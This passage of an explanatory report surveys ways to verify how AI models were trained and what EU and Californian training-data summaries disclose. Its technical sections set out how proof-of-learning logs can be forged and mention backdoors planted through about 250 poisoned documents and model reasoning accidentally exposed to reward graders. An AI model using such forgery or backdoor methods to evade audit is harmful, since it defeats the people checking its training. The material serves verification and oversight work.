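Gensyn has a commercial interest in this kind of checking. Buyers on its network get computing power from suppliers they do not trust, so they need a way to verify the work, as Gensyn's *Verde* explains. When Gensyn announced a sale of its own digital token in December 2025, it cited deterministic verification as part of what the network offers. That interest matters more for the broader claim that a single final hash "definitively proves" how the model was trained than for the hashes themselves, which others can test. A hash only identifies a result, so someone still has to repeat the training to check how that result was produced.

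Open-1B was only pretrained, so the replay does not cover post-training, the stage at which Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own training material. A difference in the last digit of one probability can change a word, and then everything the model writes after it. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers made the calculations for writing and for training agree exactly in a reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They did this to make training more stable, and their method would be only one component of an audit.

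When a model uses tools during training, a replay also needs a record of every result the tools returned. If the record included what each grader received, an auditor could look directly for exposed reasoning. But publishing a complete post-training run also requires data that others may use. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public and that other new labs buy closed datasets from brokers.

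### Whether the method could reach the largest models

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is a useful test of scale because the lab already publishes the data and code. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (23 billion here) for each token. The computation needed for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, so Marin's run needs about 700 times as much as Open-1B's. At the efficiency of Gensyn's software, a full replay would take one H100 about 1,700 years.

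The model would also be too large for a volunteer's computer. Its weights and optimizer state would fill more than five terabytes in the number formats that Open-1B uses. An auditor would need a cluster, or software that loads the model piece by piece, to replay even one step.

The slowdown is also a serious obstacle for the developer. Hall expects pretraining to last about three months. If making the run exactly repeatable slowed it fivefold, it would take 15 months, or the lab would need five times as many chips. The slowdown could be worse on a better cluster, because the slow network between Gensyn's machines slowed PyTorch more than it slowed RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues see room for improvement, mainly by computing the hashes on the GPUs instead of first copying the data to the main processor.

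Replay is less demanding if the results don't have to match exactly across different types of chip. An auditor who rents the same hardware as the developer needs only a deterministic run, with a fixed order for data and communication. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, across models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method trains a small add-on rather than the whole model, so this is still far from a frontier pretraining run. But the result suggests that a customer who pays another company for fine-tuning could check the work sooner than the public could check a frontier model.

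Secrecy is a further barrier for commercial developers. Volunteers can check Open-1B only because Gensyn published the corpus and hundreds of checkpoints. A commercial developer that published the same material would give competitors much of what they need to copy its model. It could instead let one auditor replay selected steps under a confidentiality agreement. The public would have to trust that auditor, and the auditor would need to choose the steps only after the developer had committed to the hashes.

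## Proofs and signed records for models whose training stays private

A developer that keeps its training data secret can still commit to it by publishing a hash of each dataset and checkpoint before an audit begins. The hash does not reveal the file's contents, but the developer can't swap the file later without changing the hash. The audit then has to establish that the committed data produced the committed weights. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in who sees the secret material and what everyone else has to take on trust.

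### Logging a run and rerunning parts of it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses disputes over ownership. If a thief claims to have trained a stolen model, the real owner should be able to show evidence of having trained it. During training, the owner therefore logs the weights after every *k* steps, a list of the data points in each batch, hashes of those points, and settings such as the learning rate. The owner encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.

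The verifier first checks the initial weights. Training from scratch begins with random weights, and a statistical test can show whether the initial weights look freshly drawn. In experiments with two image classifiers, the weights failed this test after about seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other. A developer that started from an existing model must also supply a log for that model.

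Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. For each pass through the data, the verifier reruns the few segments with the largest movement, because a forged log probably contains a jump somewhere. Starting from the logged weights *W*ₜ, the verifier trains on the logged batches for *k* steps and gets weights *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

*d*(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ *δ*,

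where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and *δ* is the threshold for acceptance.

The threshold allows for rounding differences between chips. Jia and colleagues set it above the largest difference measured when someone reruns an honest segment, and below the distance measured between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For the smaller classifier, rerunning one step gave a difference of 0.1% of the distance between independent models, while rerunning the entire training gave 96%. Someone who compared only the final weights could hardly tell an honest rerun from an unrelated model, so the verifier has to check short segments.

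The developer can withhold the data until the verifier asks for particular batches, but this protects little of it if training passes through the data many times. These experiments used 200 passes of 390 steps each. If the verifier reran one 12-step segment per pass, it would have a 1 − (1 − 12/390)^200, or 99.8%, chance of seeing any given image. With a single pass, as is common in pretraining, the same rate of checking would expose only 3% of the data. In either case, the verifier sees the model's weights, and Jia and colleagues assume the verifier is honest.

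### How to forge a training log

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training honestly. A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that needed less. In one, a forger who has the final weights picks a starting point and places invented checkpoints at short intervals on a straight line from there to the final weights. The forger then alters the training images until training on them hardly changes the weights. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the invented checkpoints are 0.01 apart. The verifier's rerun from one checkpoint barely changes the weights, so it ends about 0.01 from the next checkpoint, and the segment passes.

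*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the inventors of proof-of-learning, examined this forgery. It found that the verifier could easily stop it, because the forgery needed a long interval between checkpoints and a generous threshold, both of which the verifier sets. But the paper also introduced forgeries that worked under every setting tried and took a fraction of the computation. Some exploit the fixed threshold, which is too loose for small updates. Another exploits the rule for choosing segments by including some large, genuine updates, so that the verifier checks only those and not the invalid ones.

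A threshold that shrinks with the size of the update stopped every attack Fang and colleagues knew of. They could not prove that it would stop new attacks, because no theory predicts precisely how rounding noise affects training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that withstands deliberate attack as an unsolved problem.

Jia and colleagues' method is meant to defeat a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but an auditor also has to consider a developer that wants to hide a dataset. That developer has already paid for training and might pay as much again for a convincing false log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a successful check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, since many sets of weights can lie within the threshold. According to *Can Membership Inferencing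 be Refuted?* (2023), a forger can also replace data points in the log with others that produce almost identical updates. In principle, a developer could therefore list licensed articles in place of the pirated ones it trained on.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using proof-of-learning to check that a developer had trained only on data from a public trust, and not on privately collected text. It acknowledges that companies may be unwilling to reveal their training logs. Encryption does not solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to rerun any of the training.

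### Tying the order of training to the dataset

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up the auditor's problem directly. In their scheme, which they call proof-of-training-data, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, and trusts the verifier to keep them secret. To make it hard to substitute another dataset later, the developer must calculate the seed for all random choices from the data:

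*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*).

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and *r* is a number the developer picks, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one comma in a document changes the entire order. If the developer later presents a cleaned-up dataset, its order will be different and won't match the saved checkpoints. The rule also makes it hard to design documents that push the weights in a chosen direction, because until the dataset is complete, the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given document.

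To check whether checkpoints fit an order, the verifier relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just trained on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the degree of memorisation is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*,

where loss is the error in predicting the text. The developer does not train on the held-out documents, and the seed determines which ones they are. If the model's loss is 3.2 on the held-out documents and 3.1 on *d*, then *M* is 0.1. On average, *M* rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the segment that contains *d*, and then fades. The verifier samples 1% of each segment's documents and looks for the rise in the right place.

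These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

The tests exposed several kinds of cheating. If a developer splices two runs together to hide the data used early in the second, the weights jump at the splice, and later checkpoints show no memorisation of the documents before it. Invented checkpoints whose weights lie on a straight line lack the usual memorisation pattern.

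A developer might also skip some of the data it declares. The model trains on neither skipped nor held-out documents, so about a tenth of the skipped ones should have a rise in *M* within the lowest tenth of held-out results. If only 4% of a segment's declared documents fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%). Because this is only an upper limit, the verifier has to retrain a suspicious segment to confirm that any data is missing.

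Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for documents it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of GPT-2's 18 training segments, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. That is nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used to create a backdoor. Choi and colleagues therefore warn that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

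The seed rule also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer has no complete dataset to hash beforehand. If a developer does not want to hand over its data and weights, Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Apart from the test results, the verifier would receive only hashes.

### Having someone else repeat the run

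An auditor who can reproduce a run exactly doesn't need the threshold, which also removes its loopholes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method in which the developer trains with more digits than the final weights need and rounds after each operation. This removes most differences between chips. The rest arise when a result lies almost halfway between two permitted values. For example, one chip might get 2.499999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.500001 and rounds up to 3. The developer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

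The scheme is called optimistic because an auditor retrains the whole model only when a client suspects something. The auditor and the developer each hash their checkpoints in pairs, then hash the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes one level down and follow the branch that differs. For a run as long as Open-1B's, with 80,957 steps, 17 rounds of comparison would find the first disputed step if both sides had saved every checkpoint. A judge can then repeat only that step, which protects the developer from a false accusation. A developer that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit.

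Gensyn designed its system, Verde, for a customer who pays companies to train a model but trusts none of them. The customer gives the same job to at least two companies and accepts the result if they return the same weights. If the weights differ, a referee, who may be the customer, finds out which company is wrong without repeating the run.

Each company first saves, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee compares their hashes to find the first segment that ends differently. The companies rerun that segment, saving 20 checkpoints within it, and the process repeats until the disagreement is narrowed to a single step. Each company repeats about 5.3% of the run (1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + …). The referee then compares hashes within the step to find the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, where the companies had the same inputs but different outputs. Repeating that operation takes about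 a hundredth of the computing and data transfer needed to repeat the whole step.

The customer is guaranteed the correct weights if at least one company is honest. If both agree on a false answer, there is no dispute, and the customer accepts it. The customer also pays for at least two runs, each slower than usual. Gensyn measured a slowdown of about 60% when it trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on an A100 chip. The slowdown may be greater for a large run, since training Open-1B took more than five times as long as ordinary training, even without the hashing.

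Verde could suit a hospital that pays for fine-tuning, if the hospital is allowed to share its data with two companies. It is less suitable for the developer of a commercial model, because a second company with a large cluster would learn the entire training recipe. Also, if two runs match, that proves only that both carried out the same program. If the program passed a model's reasoning to the graders by mistake, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies would reproduce the mistake.

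### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a calculation without seeing the data or the weights. The developer publishes its commitments and a proof, a file that anyone can check quickly. The check establishes that a stated calculation on the committed numbers gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the numbers. Verifiers have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not an auditor or a second trainer.

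The obstacle to proving a whole training run is the amount of computation required. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves that each training step followed the declared algorithm. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 80,957 steps, as many as Open-1B had, would take more than two years. Open-1B's steps were also far larger, each processing millions of tokens with a model 160 times the size. Gensyn estimates that proofs generally take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they cover. At that ratio, proving a four-day run would take more than a century on the same machines.

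Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving the training out of the proof. The auditor first decides what to measure, usually the model's loss, and which results are acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the weights to suit the test. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on those texts and returns the result with a proof.

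The proof relies on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at very few points. A language model's calculations consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and the software represents each table as a polynomial over a finite set of about 2^255 numbers. If the developer changed even one entry, comparing the polynomials at one random point would almost certainly reveal it.

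The auditor works backwards from the claimed result. Each round replaces a claim about a layer's output with a claim about one point in its input and one point in its weights. Finally, the auditor checks the remaining claims against the test texts and the committed weights. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false result passing at roughly 1 in 2^127, assuming nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem, a standard hard problem in cryptography.

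The reported proving times for a text of 512 tokens are 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted.

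Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times instead of timing a complete proof for a trained model. For the larger range of models, they estimated some of the figures from measured curves. The method proves a result for a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

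A hospital could use such a proof to test a vendor's claim that it fine-tuned a model on medical text. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training reduced the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The hospital could set a loss limit of 1.1, wait for the vendor to commit to its weights, and then choose notes the vendor has never seen. Separate proofs for 1,000 notes would take 11 to 16 hours on one chip for a model of about a billion parameters. But the vendor has to see the notes to run the model on them, so the hospital would need permission to share them and new notes for the next test.

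zkLLMPoT certifies a property of the finished model, not how it was trained, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". A developer could produce a valid proof that a model's loss on the chosen texts was low even if the model had learned from pirated books, contained a backdoor or had its reasoning exposed to graders. Liang and colleagues themselves write that a certificate is not a broader guarantee of a model's "safety, provenance, or fitness for a particular use".

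A certified loss could still provide some evidence about training data. Oren and colleagues' order test for contamination needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not return. Because the loss is calculated from the same probabilities, a developer could prove the test's results while keeping the weights secret. The results would have the same limits as for an open model, and auditors would need assurance that the committed weights belong to the model on sale. Proofs of which model gave an answer, such as Anthropic's FlashProve, can help show this but do not cover training.

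### Signed claims about a model file

A signed statement takes much less work to produce than a proof. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model file must pass before an organisation fine-tunes or deploys it. Suppose a hospital wants to install a vendor's model for drafting visit notes. The vendor supplies two sets of claims with the file. The training claims identify the versions of the data, training code and software libraries, and include hashed summaries of the settings and the type of chip. The release claims cover the file's format, any program code inside it, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The vendor signs the claims together with the file's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file without being detected.

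When the file arrives, the gate computes its hash and compares it with the signed one. It checks that the signature is the vendor's and that no required claim is missing. It rejects formats that can run hidden code while loading, and scans the file and its software packages. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons. The hospital still gives an admitted model only the permissions it needs.

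Tan and colleagues describe a less orderly case in which a team downloads a model from a public website. The file has no signature, and its format allows code to run when it is loaded. The gate quarantines the file and lists what is missing. The team can then obtain a signed version or convert the file to a safe format. The team can also load the file in an isolated environment and block it if it tries to contact an outside server.

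The proposal is a position paper and has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate catches and how many harmless files it holds up. They also warn that scans can miss a subtle backdoor, which lies in the weights and not in program code.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A vendor's signature on a claim that it removed all patient names from a dataset remains valid even if its filter skipped half the files. The signer may also be mistaken, as Anthropic may have been when it stated that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the model's chain of thought.

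Signatures still make false claims riskier. The vendor cannot easily deny making the claim, a customer can cite it in a contract, and an auditor who later gains access knows which dataset to open. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies unable to share their logs could publish signed pointers. Each pointer would identify an entry in the private log and give a model's hash and a few harmless details. A hospital's own records could then refer to the vendor's entry for the training run, and an auditor with access to both could follow the link.

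Ojewale and colleagues propose a hash chain for these logs. If one company controls the whole log, it could rewrite an old entry and recompute every later hash. They therefore mention registering hashes with an outside timestamping service, which would make changes to the registered history detectable.

### Signatures made by the chip

Secure hardware can reduce reliance on the developer's word. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. NVIDIA's H100 chips offer one. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. If the training program also hashes its data and the weights it produces, the signed record can link the program, data and weights. A verifier could then confirm that a given program produced the model from a given dataset, without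 seeing the data or the weights.

The verifier has to trust the chip's design and the secrecy of its key. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* warns that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, since the attacker could use it to sign false records. In an audit, the developer is a possible attacker, and it may own the chips and have unlimited physical access to them. In a large run, thousands of keys must stay secret. Training in the protected environment is also slower.

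Even a perfectly secure chip only certifies which program ran. If that program contains the error that exposed reasoning to graders, the chip will still sign the record. An auditor with access to the code could at least be sure it was the version the developer used, and could find the error there.

The table compares the methods by what they would add to a developer's own statement.

| Method | What it proves | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model tried |
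|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The checked steps are plausible | That the threshold and choice of segments defeat forgery | Stored checkpoints and partial reruns | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters |
| Proof-of-training-data | Most of the declared data went in, in the declared order | That no small addition or new attack escaped the tests | About 1.3% of training, plus reruns | GPT-2, 124 million; memorisation pattern only, 1 billion |
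| Retraining by an auditor | The declared program and data gave these exact weights | The auditor, or a judge if there is a dispute | A full second run with extra digits | GPT-2, 117 million |
| Verde | The declared program and data gave these exact weights | That at least one trainer is honest | At least two slowed runs | Llama, 1 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Kaizen) | Each step followed the declared algorithm on committed data | The cryptography and its software | About 15 minutes per step | Image classifier, 10 million |
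| zkLLMPoT | The committed model reaches a stated result on the auditor's texts | The cryptography, and that the committed model is the one on sale | 41–59 seconds at about 1 billion parameters, 131 seconds at 13 billion | 13 billion, from timings of separate operations |
| Signed claims | Who made a statement about which file | The signer's honesty and competence | Not yet measured for the gate | None |
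| Secure hardware | Which program ran on which data | The chip's maker and the secrecy of every key | Slower training | – |

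## Published summaries of training data in the European Union and California

Developers choose whether to provide hashes, proofs and signed records, but the European Union and California require them to publish summaries of their training data. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to check the summary against the data.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that put models such as Claude or GPT on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the text, lists four duties. A provider must document the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright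 law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Of these documents, only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation covers the whole training process, but the authorities must keep it confidential. A hospital that buys a note-drafting assistant would receive neither this documentation nor the information for product builders, which would go to the assistant's vendor. Developers of free open-source models must also publish a summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 53.

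### What the European template requires

Providers must write the summary on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. For each kind of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. The ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The provider also gives the date of the newest data and describes the languages.

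The required detail depends on where the data came from. A provider must name and link any free public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text, used in training. If a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the provider could leave out the name of a dataset of 290 billion tokens. For comparison, the whole training run of Open-1B used 400 billion tokens. For data licensed from rights holders, the provider only has to state that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It does not have to name other private datasets unless they are already publicly known.

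The form requires the most detail about websites that the provider crawled itself, using its own software to visit and copy them. The provider must name the crawler, explain how it treats paywalls and requests not to copy, and give the first and last month of collection. It must also list the top 10% of domains (site names such as example.com), ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Other fields cover data from the provider's own users, the names of other AI models whose output it trained on, respect for copyright reservations, and the removal of illegal content.

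The Commission left the proportions in which providers mix their sources out of its form because it regards them as potential trade secrets. The form also has no field for what training rewarded. Anthropic has published a summary for Claude Mythos Preview, but even a perfect summary would not have disclosed that reward code could read the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes. It also would not reveal a few hundred poisoned pages from a small website, because the site would not be on the list of largest domains. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes the related objection to both the European and the Californian rules that a summary of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that guided how people assembled it.

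### What developers have published

Since 2 August 2025, a provider has had to publish the summary by the time a model goes on the market. Providers of models on sale before that date have until August 2027. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, when customers had been using GPT-5.2 for months.

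The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for these summaries and grades them. It had found 39 by 7 August, when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The timing suggests that the threat of fines persuaded companies to publish.

The lab's preliminary list of models without a summary also grew, from 20 to 46, as the lab looked at more models. Both times, these made up about a third of all the models it listed. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, attributed most of the early gaps to the extra time for older models, but that cannot explain the missing summary for Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February 2026. Some gaps may still be lawful,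 because one summary can cover several models. For instance, if GPT-5.6 Sol were built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary for Luna might be enough.

The lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and one for usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Small open developers did best. The Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+, and a summary from the French company Pleias received an A+ for both. OpenAI's language models received a C+ and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C, and Meta's Muse Spark and most of Anthropic's models received a C and a D+. The grades reflect the lab's view of how much detail the law requires, and the AI Office may accept less.

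Comparing the entries with the template makes the gaps easy to see. The examples below come from Google's (2026) summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Maynard's comparison, and the lab's August findings.

| The provider must state | What large developers entered |
|---|---|
| The size range for text | OpenAI for GPT-5.5, Google for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta for Muse Spark all ticked "more than 10 trillion" tokens |
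| The names of large public datasets | Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition |
| The crawler's name | Mistral gave none |
| The first and last month of crawling | Google gave the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and no starting month |
| The top 10% of crawled domains | Google named types of site, such as educational and government websites |
| Whether it used data from users | OpenAI and Meta ticked yes |
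| How it removed illegal content | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures; xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material |

The most serious omission is the names of the crawled sites, because the template explicitly requires them. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the sites it crawled. Google's description would fit almost any large web crawl, and it used nearly the same wording for another model, Gemma 4.

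The size ranges are also no longer informative. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same range as GPT-5.5, and Maynard notes that the ranges do not distinguish a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 50 trillion. Similarly, a developer that licensed one small archive ticks the same yes-or-no box as one that trained almost entirely on licensed text.

The summaries contain some information that is hard to find elsewhere. On the question about training on user data, OpenAI's answer refers to products such as ChatGPT and Codex, while the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 answered no. A hospital whose staff use a chatbot would want to know this. But the question does not cover customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, so the hospital could not learn from the answer whether its vendor had trained a special model on patients' notes.

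Buyers also need to know which version of a model a summary covers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September and states that its information on the types and amounts of data also applies to all subsequent releases of the model. The Commission requires an update every six months if further training makes the summary out of date, or sooner if the change is significant. Until OpenAI issues an update, buyers have to assume that the September description still fits the release on sale.

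Outsiders can check only a few of these entries. If a provider names its crawler, website owners can look for it in their access logs. A visit shows that the provider collected the page, but not that it trained on it. The absence of visits proves little, because the provider could have taken the page from Common Crawl. If the provider named the edition of Common Crawl it used, anyone could look up which pages that edition contained. Statistical tests on the model can sometimes contradict a claim that a text was left out, but no outside test can confirm that a list of sources is complete.

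### What the AI Office checks

The AI Office can do much more than a website owner. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

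But under limits set by the European Commission, the Office may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether the provider trained on any particular content. It could therefore penalise Google for naming types of site instead of domains. If Google then supplied a list that left out one large domain, this check would not normally reveal the omission.

The Office could catch some false statements by comparing the public summary with the confidential technical documentation. The developer writes both, so agreement would not prove much, but a contradiction would show that at least one is wrong. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which an employee who knows that a summary is false can use to report it. Whistleblowing may be more promising,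 since employees have seen the data.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and then risks a fine. The Commission separately asked some leading developers about security and how much access they give outside evaluators.

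*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. All the enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

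### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary covers, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it and whether collection continues, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The EU template covers this last point only for datasets that the provider does not name.

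An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings could use such a summary to find a possible source and the dates of collection. She still could not establish whether the drawing was in the data, because the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

xAI objects to publishing even a summary of its training data, and sued California's attorney general in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises xAI's argument that AI developers invest heavily in finding good data, and that publishing what they found destroys its value as a trade secret. xAI argues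 that California would therefore be taking private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the law also violates the constitutional protection of free speech.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but he did not find that it was likely to win, the standard for an injunction. On 18 November xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. xAI has published summaries for two Grok models in the EU. The summaries received transparency grades of C and C+, so a company can evidently publish such a document without revealing much to competitors.

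Rights holders want the detail that xAI wants to withhold. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that under the European rules a publisher who sues must still prove that the developer used its work. A broad description of sources does little to help prove this. A task force of the CSPLA (2024), which advises the French culture ministry on copyright, argued before the template appeared that the AI Act leaves room to require a list of the protected works used. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges.

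Developers have a reason to say as little as possible in the summaries, because the details would help a publisher prove its case against them. The Law Society acknowledges that the summaries may expose developers to lawsuits. A list of the largest domains would help an auditor look for bias or poisoned pages, but it would also show competitors where to find good data.

The template's notice offers a possible compromise by recommending that providers tell individual rights holders, on request, whether a particular domain was in the training data. A newspaper could then find out whether its own site was included without the provider publishing the whole list. But answering is voluntary, and the newspaper would have to rely on the provider's answer unless an auditor searched the corpus.

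### How Stanford scores transparency

Researchers at Stanford University have compared developers' disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of their study, which scores each company out of 100 for disclosing specified items of information. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google receives a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how a site can opt out. The point is for the disclosure and does not certify that the crawlers behave as described.

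The index's average score was 37 in 2023, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The index covered ten developers in 2023 and thirteen in 2025, so changes in the group may explain part of the movement, though a fall of 18 points in one year is large.

Training data has been a weak area from the beginning. In 2023, no company earned the point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data. The 2025 edition found that companies tend to publish results on their models' capabilities and risks but often say too little about whether the training data contained test questions. It also found problems with reproducibility and third-party involvement.

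Some companies do not disclose even basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI a score of zero in this category. Developers that publish their weights scored higher on average than those that do not, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which have all released well-known open models, were in the bottom half.

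The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The Stanford researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Most large developers similarly received European grades near C for transparency. A better summary would reveal some of what a company keeps secret and might lead to a lawsuit, and no regulator has yet fined anyone for a vague one.

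## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

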